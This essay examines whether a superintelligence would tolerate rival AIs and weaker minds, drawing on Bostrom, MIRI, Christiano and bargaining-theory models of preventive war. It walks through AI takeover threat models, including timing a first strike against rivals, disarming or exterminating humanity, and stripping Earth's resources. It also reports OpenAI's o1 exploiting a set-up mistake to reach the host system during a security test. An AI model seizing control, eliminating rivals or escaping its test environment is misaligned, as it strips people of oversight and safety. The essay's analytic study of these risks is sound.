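# Whether a superintelligence could coexist with lesser intelligences, and what human history shows

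## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one yet. People who expect one have argued for decades about whether it would live alongside other minds or get rid of them. Many of them look to history because humans are the only known species that is far cleverer than everything around it.

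The question has two parts. One is whether the first superintelligence would tolerate rivals, meaning agents that can block its plans or soon could, such as a second superintelligence in another company's data centre. The other is whether it would tolerate minds too weak to be rivals, including humans, animals and lesser AIs. The answers can differ, just as a government that bans private armies may have no quarrel with farmers. But the two parts are linked because the weak may be able to build a rival, since people who made one superintelligence can probably make another.

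### The terms

A superintelligence would outdo the best people at research, programming, persuasion and military planning all at once. Superiority at a single task is not enough. Chess programs beat every human at chess, and Katja Grace and her co-authors point out in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, on the AI Impacts wiki, that a calculator beats every human at sums without dominating anybody. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions a stricter usage, in which the machine surpasses even the combined intelligence of humanity, but the weaker definition is enough to raise the question of coexistence.

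An AI is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its makers, or humanity, would want it to have. Suppose a hospital trains a system to cure patients and scores it on recorded recoveries. If the system ends up pursuing recorded recoveries rather than actual ones, it can serve its goal by falsifying records, without any malice toward patients. Even an aligned AI can be bad for most people if it is faithful only to one company or government.

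*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that the same means are useful for very different final goals. An AI that aims to prove theorems and one that aims to produce steel would both do better with more electricity, more computers and nobody able to switch them off. If the thesis is right, we can predict something about how a superintelligence would treat lesser intelligences without knowing its final goal.

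A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world, whether or not it does so. A state would have one if its AI could disable every other country's weapons, including nuclear missiles, before anyone could fire back. Many experts doubt that AI will ever confer such a lead. Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" for views on which AI takes over some or most human work but never enables one actor to prevail over all the others. For people who hold such views, the question of coexistence has little practical point, because it is about what would happen if one mind did get that far ahead.

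A holder who did use the advantage could create what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that no one could threaten or thwart. A singleton may contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. But it cannot contain a rival, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. The existence of a singleton would therefore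 rule out rivals without determining whether weaker minds could coexist with it.

The alternative is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several powerful agents persist and none can overrule the rest. The Cold War is the familiar example, though it had only two poles. An AI version might have four or five systems of similar strength, each run by a different company or state and able to stop the others.

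### Three grades of coexistence

Someone who expects humans to coexist with a superintelligence may mean only that humans will not die out, or may mean much more. We can distinguish three grades of coexistence: the weaker party survives, it governs itself, or it keeps a share of power over the common future.

Gorillas in a protected park survive, and within its boundary they run most of their own affairs: they choose where to feed and which group to join, and they settle their quarrels without a ranger. But they have no say in where the boundary runs, whether a road crosses the forest, or whether the next government keeps the park. Humans therefore coexist with these gorillas at the first grade, more or less at the second, and not at the third. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "the gorilla problem", which concerns whether humans can keep their "supremacy and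 autonomy" beside much more intelligent machines. Those are the upper two grades, so a world could fail Russell's test even if every human were alive and well.

Pets fit the scheme differently. Elon Musk has long predicted that after superintelligence the human race will be "like pet Labradors", according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. A Labrador gets regular meals and veterinary care, which most gorillas can't count on, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Comfort is therefore a poor guide to grade, and a forecast that people will be rich and healthy under a superintelligence does not imply that they will govern themselves.

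The lower grades also depend on the top one. A party with no share of power keeps its life and liberties for as long as the stronger party wants or needs it to. That could be a very long time if the stronger party's goals are kind and stable. But those goals are then the weaker party's only protection, and it has no remedy if they prove unkind or unstable.

### Where the comparison comes from

In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, predicted that humans would in time become the inferior race, and that man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He wrote that machines had developed from the lever to the great steamships much as species develop, only faster, and that people were daily giving them more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

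Butler professed to find this rather comfortable. He argued that humans on the whole treat their domestic animals well (he counted the eating of meat among the benefits to the animals), and that machines would have a solid reason to treat humans well too, because they would depend on people to feed, mend and above all build them. That dependence would last until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought was very far off. He nevertheless called for the immediate destruction of every machine on Earth. The letter is obviously partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but its reasoning is still useful. Butler expects humans to survive but lose their supremacy, and the only reason he gives for their survival is that machines would need human labour.

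Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that Butler reworked the letter for his satire *Erewhon* (1872). In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could improve one another's thinking. He said that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", in the way Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

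It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2018) interprets his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony, and points to another of his remarks, that "the pig or the rat" might supersede humanity too. Either way, Turing offers little support for any particular forecast, because he did not say what the machines would do with control.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, described how machines could come to exceed human intelligence. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human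 intelligence far behind. Good was not pessimistic about this, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. A docile machine could help its makers with everything else, including control, but if the machine were not docile, they would be relying on something far cleverer than themselves to design its own restraints.

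### The argument in late 2026

AI has since come much closer to what Good described. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). OpenAI, Meta and several smaller companies openly aim to build superintelligence. Butler's condition is also weakening. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and speeds up work on the next model (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*), although people still build the chips and the power stations.

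In the same month, the heads of these companies disagreed publicly about whether humans should ever hand decisions to such a system. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. The reasoning she described starts with self-driving cars, which should mostly replace human drivers once statistics show that they are safer. Similarly, once an AI can cure diseases or avert disasters better than anyone alive, refusing to let it decide looks irrational, perhaps even unethical. She also cited an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, though he has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept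 a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", as quoted in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026), but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he said is often a good thing. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios, Mills's outlet, stood by its story. Altman had already stated almost the same principle at a conference that month, calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing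 human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

The harder disagreement is about whether anyone can act on the principle. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls the expectation that AI will take over the running of institutions a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share it because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) observed that the proposal does not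 specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that company leaders know a handover is unwelcome and have no better plan, and that the only sound alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence at all.

The disagreement is almost entirely about the third grade of coexistence, and about power that people would give up willingly. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government works well enough for cars. It is harder to maintain when the task is building the next AI, and he accepts that this task may need limits. People could also keep the third grade formally but lose it in practice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years no human will understand finance, politics or science. People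 might still vote then, but it is hard to see what they would be deciding. All of these speakers are discussing what humans should do with their power, but a misaligned superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could take that power without waiting for humans to decide.

Writers who ask what a superintelligence would do of its own accord fall roughly into three groups. Some, including Bostrom, have argued that the first superintelligence could well prevent any rival from arising. Others expect it to displace weaker minds without hostility, much as people displace animals when they clear a forest for the land. A third group replies that coexistence would benefit even the stronger side. All three can cite precedents from the historical record, which includes the disappearance of the Neanderthals and other human species, the fate of animals under human dominance, meetings between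 unequal human societies, and dominant states' treatment of rising rivals. Writers also dispute whether evidence about humans applies to AI. The most direct evidence, though also the newest, is how existing AI systems have treated other AIs and people.

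## The case that a first superintelligence would permit no rival

Bostrom wrote in his essay on singletons that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue this more bluntly. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 position statement, says that a superintelligence with "an easy way to eliminate all rivals" would probably use it.

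The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The superintelligence has goals that it pursues over a long period.
2. A rival with different goals could block them.
3. The superintelligence can stop rivals now, at low cost to itself.
4. The longer it waits, the harder this becomes.
5. So it acts now, and nobody remains who could block it.

Even an aligned AI, devoted to human welfare and free of hatred and ambition, would have good reason to stop a rival that might harm people. Sebastian Hagen made this point in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that an AI that wanted to prevent murder and torture everywhere would find it very useful to stay in ultimate control, however little it wanted for itself.

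### Goals, obstacles and the people who could build a second one

MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals because goals come with the ability to finish long projects. Building a railway, for example, takes years, and landslides, strikes and steel shortages will disrupt any plan. To complete such projects reliably, an AI has to keep working toward the same result whatever gets in the way. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plan whenever an opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. A rival that wants the same land for something else is an obstacle like a landslide, but one that can also plan.

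This argument does not apply to every possible AI. A system that answers one request and then stops has little reason to prevent a rival from appearing next year. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one city's water clean, gains little from ruling the world, though it might still have reason to remove anyone who could shut off its pumps. But companies want systems that can run long projects by themselves, so the premise probably holds for at least some of the AIs that matter.

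MIRI argues that people could threaten the first superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. On this view, the first would act against humans, despite their weakness, because of the rivals they could make. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose any fight with a superintelligence. A 2025 Lawfare review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their comparison of humanity to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that taking humanity apart for materials is probably easier than building everything to withstand whatever people make next.

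### Why a deal might not hold

Fighting is wasteful, so why would two AIs not divide what they would fight over instead? The political scientist James Fearon addressed the same puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If war destroys something of value, some division must exist that both sides prefer to fighting, so a theory of war has to explain why they sometimes fail to agree on it.

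Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing power. Each would lose 10 units in a war, and A would have an 80% chance of winning. A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 units from fighting, and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives A between 70 and 90 units is therefore better for both. This interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width, 20 units, is the total they would waste by fighting.

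Now suppose there are 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and a war permanently settles who gets them. B is growing so fast that A's chance of winning will drop to 30% by next year. If A attacks today, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 units this year. Next year B could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a war, so B will accept no less than 60, which leaves at most 40 for A. Peace therefore gives A at most 140 units, so A does better to attack.

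Both would prefer that A take 80 units each year. A would then have 160 instead of the 150 it could expect from war, and B would have 40 instead of 30. But next year B will be strong enough to get 60, and nothing will hold it to the 20 it agreed to. Even if B is sincere today, A has no reason to rely on its promise, because B will be in a much stronger position when the time comes to keep it. This is a *commitment problem*, and a war that a declining power starts for this reason is a *preventive war*.

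Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several explanations of war that seem different. Whether a shift leads to war depends on its size relative to what fighting would destroy. In the example, a deal can survive as long as A's chance of victory next year stays above 40%, because B can compensate A in advance for a smaller decline.

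A superintelligence might expect to benefit from victory for much longer than two years. Over a hundred years, a one-off loss of 10 units would be trivial, so A would attack even if it expected its chance of winning to fall only from 80% to 79%. If each side instead lost a tenth of the whole century's output, A would attack only if it expected its chance to fall below about 60%. The case for attacking early therefore depends heavily on how much the war would destroy. It also assumes that A cares about the distant future as much as about next year, which is plausible for some goals but not for all.

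### Whether the leader could strike in time

A first superintelligence that wanted to stop its rivals would also need time to do it. Bostrom gives an example in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and another three months to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would therefore have a strong superintelligence three months before its nearest competitor reached the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

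The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out a more general model in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one AI or several will end up in charge. They assume that each AI goes through a takeoff, a period that ends once it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. Three durations decide the outcome:

- Lag time is the interval between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of its rival's.
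- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after its takeoff, to carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the rival needs, after its own takeoff, to make itself safe.

If both takeoffs last equally long, their length cancels out, and a single power results when

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Bostrom thought the shape of the takeoff mattered because an accelerating takeoff widens the gap between competitors. In this model the shape makes no difference, because an attack succeeds whenever it comes before the defence is ready, no matter how much more intelligent one side is.

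Nobody knows the three durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each with a bell curve and calculate how likely it is that lag and defence together exceed attack. In their first case, the lag averages 60 units of time (days, for example), the attack 6 and the defence 3, so the leader's average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. With standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, the margin has a standard deviation of about 3.3, and a single power is practically certain. In their second case, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3. The average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the probability of a single power is about 0.003. If the attack averaged 18 units instead of 30, the odds would be even.

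They also derive a lower bound that needs no exact durations. If either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack, the leader wins regardless of the third duration. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. This person might assign 70% to the ordering lag > attack > defence, 20% to lag > defence > attack, and 1% to each of the two orderings in which defence takes longest. The probability of a single power is then at least 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the attack takes longest and the leader may or may not win. All these numbers are illustrative guesses, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the lag lasts several months.

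That lag is open to doubt, since several companies are pursuing superintelligence at once. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarises and then disputes the common objection that AI will develop gradually and in many places, as industry did in the Industrial Revolution. On that view, some other projects will therefore always be only slightly behind the front-runner, and they will form coalitions against it.

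But even a short lag may leave a rival far behind. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. A rival one week behind would then lag by almost two hundred years of thought. Faster thinking shortens the time needed for both attack and defence but not the one-week lag, and this favours the leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would not speed up nearly as much. If an attack needed new factories, it could take months however quickly the attacker thought. Close competitors would then have time to protect themselves, though they might have none if the attack came through software.

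Another difficulty for the leader is its small size compared with the rest of the world, and members of Grace's reading group disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that a project would not need to outproduce the world if it could gain control of a well-chosen part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start seizing theirs. Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. They therefore disagreed mainly about how likely such a jump is.

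Defence time is just as uncertain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take their model of an attack from computer security, where both sides search the defender's systems for flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender repairs its flaw, but there is a 99% chance that the attacker found a different one, so the attack almost always succeeds. If the defender invests enough to find and repair all 100, the attack fails however hard the attacker searches. Attack therefore has the advantage when both sides invest little, and defence may have it when both invest a lot. If people used AI to repair most of the world's important software before a superintelligence arrived, its first cyberattack would be much harder, though the repairs would not protect anyone from an engineered biological virus.

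A leader that could win might still decide not to try. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 40 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if its chance of success is above 40%. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −1,000, it needs a chance of about 95%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure would be disastrous. Bostrom thinks risk aversion has helped restrain human states, and an AI might have less of it.

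More competitors make an attack less attractive. An AI with a 92% chance of beating each of ten rivals would have only a 43% chance of beating all ten, if the chances were independent. They would not be fully independent, since ten similar systems might share a flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think an AI would be more inclined to defend itself if it were unsure whether it was ahead or behind. Secrecy could therefore help keep the peace. In Fearon's theory, secrecy is instead a cause of war, because each side has a motive to bluff about its strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a different conclusion because they assume that AIs will not bargain.

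### Deals, mergers and disobedient helpers

They make that assumption because the stronger side's promises may be worthless too. A weaker AI could give the leader something in exchange for being left alone, but the leader could accept it and attack later, possibly with a better chance of winning. They allow an exception for AIs designed with a basic drive to tell the truth and keep agreements.

This may be the weakest part of their model, because AIs could have ways of binding themselves that states lack. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes several. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise is honest, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They might also merge, or jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals. In the earlier example, A and B could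 write the 80–20 split into a successor's goals and then shut themselves down, so B would no longer exist to demand 60 units the next year.

It is hard to say how well this would work. A would have to be sure that B had not hidden a copy of itself. No one can yet read an AI's goals from its internal workings confidently enough, though a superintelligence might learn to. And if A were nearly certain that it could win with few losses, the best deal B could get would give it almost nothing.

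A successful merger would leave one power in charge anyway. Bostrom counts advanced minds as a singleton if they all converge on the same values or all adopt a moral code that enforces itself. The blogger xuenay (2016) wondered how we would distinguish several AIs that share all their information from one AI with many parts, and suspected the difference is one of degree. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* treats any number of instances working toward the same end as a single AI. The claim that there will be no rival is therefore compatible with a world full of AIs, as long as none of them can or will obstruct the rest.

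The economist Joshua Gans drew a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of controlling AIs. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he considered an AI that could gain power only by developing another AI specialised in gaining it. The maker would have the same problem controlling the specialist that humans have controlling the maker, and the specialist might keep the resources for its own purposes. An AI that foresaw this might choose not to seek power at all. This result applies if growth requires a separate agent with a separate goal, but not if the AI can improve itself or run exact copies without changing its goal. The restraint would also disappear once a human or machine solved the alignment problem.

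### Whether one or many would be safer for humans

If a leader will suppress its rivals whenever it can, people might try to prevent any AI from becoming able to do so. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour this approach. Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI takes over, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are fifty AIs, about five will probably be aligned, and there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will be. Even if most were misaligned, humans might have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do.

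I would put less weight on these numbers than they suggest at first sight.

The calculation treats the fifty AIs as independent, but developers use similar methods and data, so one fault could easily affect all fifty. The aligned minority must also be able to protect people, and if attack is much easier than defence, a single hostile AI may cause a catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves worry about long wars between AIs in which humans are the civilian casualties.

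Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would have a place in any coalition. AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. People don't consider a farmer a thief or refuse to trade with him because he takes eggs from a hen, and one AI need not think worse of another for taking things from people. Humans could not join in building a trusted successor either, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

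Having many AIs of similar strength would let developers learn from mistakes. If the first superintelligence takes over, its makers get only one attempt at aligning it. Where other AIs are strong enough to prevent a takeover, they can contain a faulty system while developers study it and build a better one, which is how most technologies have become safe. Coming second would also be less disastrous, so developers would have less reason to neglect safety in order to win. But competition might gradually favour AIs that put all their effort into growth over those that spend some of it on people, even if every AI started out aligned.

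Bostrom saw a similar trade-off. A singleton could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and restrain competition that selects for ruthless growth. But if it went bad, so would the whole civilisation, and no healthier society would remain to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set an example. A single superintelligence therefore looks better the more confident its makers can be that they have aligned it, and at present they have little basis for confidence. That favours having many, provided that defence is strong and they don't all have the same faults. But more companies shouldn't necessarily join the race. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that extra projects would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems at all. The two authors have more confidence in measures that strengthen defences or make a failed attack worse for the attacker.

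### Killing rivals or only disarming them

The argument's conclusion is that nobody will remain who can block the superintelligence. It could take away most of a competing AI's hardware, stop the competitor from growing or change its goals, without having to destroy it. Hagen thought a benevolent AI would sabotage a dangerous project or contain whatever the project produced, and could do either by interfering with hardware, without attacking any humans. A misaligned AI would have the same options.

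Soares compares killing everyone with building infrastructure that could withstand the next superintelligence, but the first superintelligence could also prevent people from making another. MIRI has proposed ways for governments to do this, by identifying the organisations involved, tracking the relevant hardware, and restricting advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. If human officials could enforce such a ban without killing anyone, a machine capable of defeating all of humanity could presumably do so too. The danger of a second superintelligence therefore gives the first a strong reason to control chips and data centres, but a much weaker reason to kill the people who use them.

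The weaker reason may still be enough to make an AI that places no value on human life exterminate humanity. It would otherwise have to enforce its ban for as long as humans existed, and better algorithms might eventually let them build something dangerous with ordinary computers. Killing them would end that risk permanently. But an attempt at extermination would give every government and every weaker AI a reason to resist, and an early superintelligence might still need people to run its power stations and chip factories. Both deterrents would weaken as machines took over the work. Even a slight concern for people could lead a superintelligence to disarm them instead, since the extra policing would take few of its resources once it was in firm control.

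A disarmed humanity would survive and might manage most of its own affairs, but it could not lift the ban. It would also go on using land, energy and metals that the superintelligence might want for something else, and being harmless would not protect humanity from losing them.

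## The case that weaker minds are displaced without hostility

A species can be harmless to a more powerful one and still be in its way. When a water company floods a valley to make a reservoir, it drowns the voles and beetles there without any hostility towards them, and most of the engineers never think about them. Many people who worry about AI expect a superintelligence to treat humanity in much the same way.

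Stuart Russell's gorilla problem is the best-known version of the worry. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in the Cato Institute's review, he says that some ten million years ago the gorillas' ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Nobody planned this, and few people have ever wished gorillas harm.

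Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls the same idea the "second species" argument. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) he warns that humans could end up as "only Earth's second most powerful" species, no longer able to bring about a future worth having. He breaks the argument into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
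3. Those goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In his conclusion he ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident in the first, followed by the fourth, the third and the second.

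The first premise looks stronger now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The fourth relies on the human example, and AI Impacts lists some objections to it. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Humans may also owe their position less to individual brainpower than to culture, which lets them store and pass on what they learn. Neither objection is very reassuring. Elephants and moths want different things, so they have little to fight over. AIs can copy what one has learned directly into another, which should make them better at culture than people are.

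The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Ngo supports it by arguing that many training environments reward the pursuit of goals, and that goals learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope. But he concedes that he may have relied too much on the comparison with humans, who succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence. A highly intelligent AI without any such drive could leave the world alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes the argument as a two-sentence summary but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

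Even if all four premises are true, they only show that humans would lose control. To conclude that humans would die, we must also assume that the AI gives their lives too little weight to affect what it does. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### How indifference could kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers an AI that is indifferent to people. Living things store energy, and such an AI could burn them to speed up its own projects slightly. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun has vastly more energy than that, but the AI could use both, and it would gain from burning the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a *Dyson sphere*, a shell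 of collectors that catches all the light, Earth would freeze even if the AI left the biosphere alone.

A host of the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why an AI would not just fly off somewhere more interesting. According to the transcript of that follow-up session, he answered that it could, but that it would colonise the universe slightly earlier by using up what is nearby. Being early has some value because the expansion of the universe constantly puts more galaxies out of reach of anything leaving from here.

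Paul Christiano, replying under Soares's post, thought that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate long before a Dyson sphere mattered. Rough arithmetic supports him. Humans use about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. If an AI ran its factories on nuclear fusion and doubled today's power use every year, in about thirteen years the factories would give off as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. Earth would then be roughly 50°C hotter, not counting feedbacks. The AI could cause this without deciding to kill anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends.

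*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends the argument beyond humans to every other civilisation within the AI's reach. Unless a superintelligence happens to value minds unlike its own, it would probably take the resources they need to survive. Animals, weaker AIs and any nearby aliens would be in the same position as people.

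### A favour that costs almost nothing

A common reply is that space is enormous, so a superintelligence could easily do without Earth. Yudkowsky answered it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6,400 km at a distance *d* of about 150 million km. The share of sunlight it intercepts is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun:

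πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to give Earth daylight would lose that fraction of the energy it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could afford to give you but won't.

Yudkowsky means only that Arnault's wealth is little reason to expect him to spend $77 on any particular thing. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but he would do so mostly because he wanted it, not because he was rich. Even if he gave money away at random, any particular gift would be unlikely, because his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

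He is right that the size of the solar system does not by itself protect people. But an AI that wanted people to live would hardly need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting an AI to want all the sunlight is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text. The program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a set-up mistake that gave it access to the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program that output the text. Yudkowsky argues that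 training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it this tenacious by default, and that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

The o1 episode is decent evidence that training produces persistence, but the model was persistent only about its immediate task. To want the whole output of a star, a system would also need a goal of enormous scope, and this is still the hardest part of Ngo's second premise to establish. But if there are many superintelligences, one with such a goal is enough to use up the sunlight, unless the others stop it.

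### What a little care would buy

Christiano had already challenged the other half of the argument in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post. He accepted that an AI might need a reason to spare people, but thought a very weak one would be enough. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month, or only by hours or days if AI progress is as fast as MIRI expects. Even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would therefore outweigh the incidental gains.

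People readily pay this kind of price for things they hardly care about. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100. Christiano thought most societies would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Because preferences form in messy ways, he saw many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine lowering the probability of this to 50%, but not to 10%.

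He still gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions, but he thought pure indifference was a less likely cause than several others. AIs at war with one another might strip people of resources to gain a few decisive days. A weak AI might kill people because it had no gentler way to win, or might carry out threats to make them surrender. An AI might also want something incompatible with human life, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

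Soares replied that his post was only about AIs that don't care about humans at all, and that he had not thought much about those that do. He did not dispute the resources that sparing humans would take. But he believed that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, an outcome he would still count as killing everyone. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might decide to abolish the suffering of wild animals, which would make nature very different from what it is now.

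Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed with Christiano almost completely. He added that most people care much more about whether they and their families get killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them they will almost certainly die needs to be right.

Both sides therefore agree that an AI with complete power and complete indifference would kill everyone. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is, and neither has much evidence. Christiano can cite one example, humans, who are intelligent and care a little about the weak. Soares can answer that evolution shaped humans in ways that nobody is repeating with AI.

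### Greenblatt's estimate

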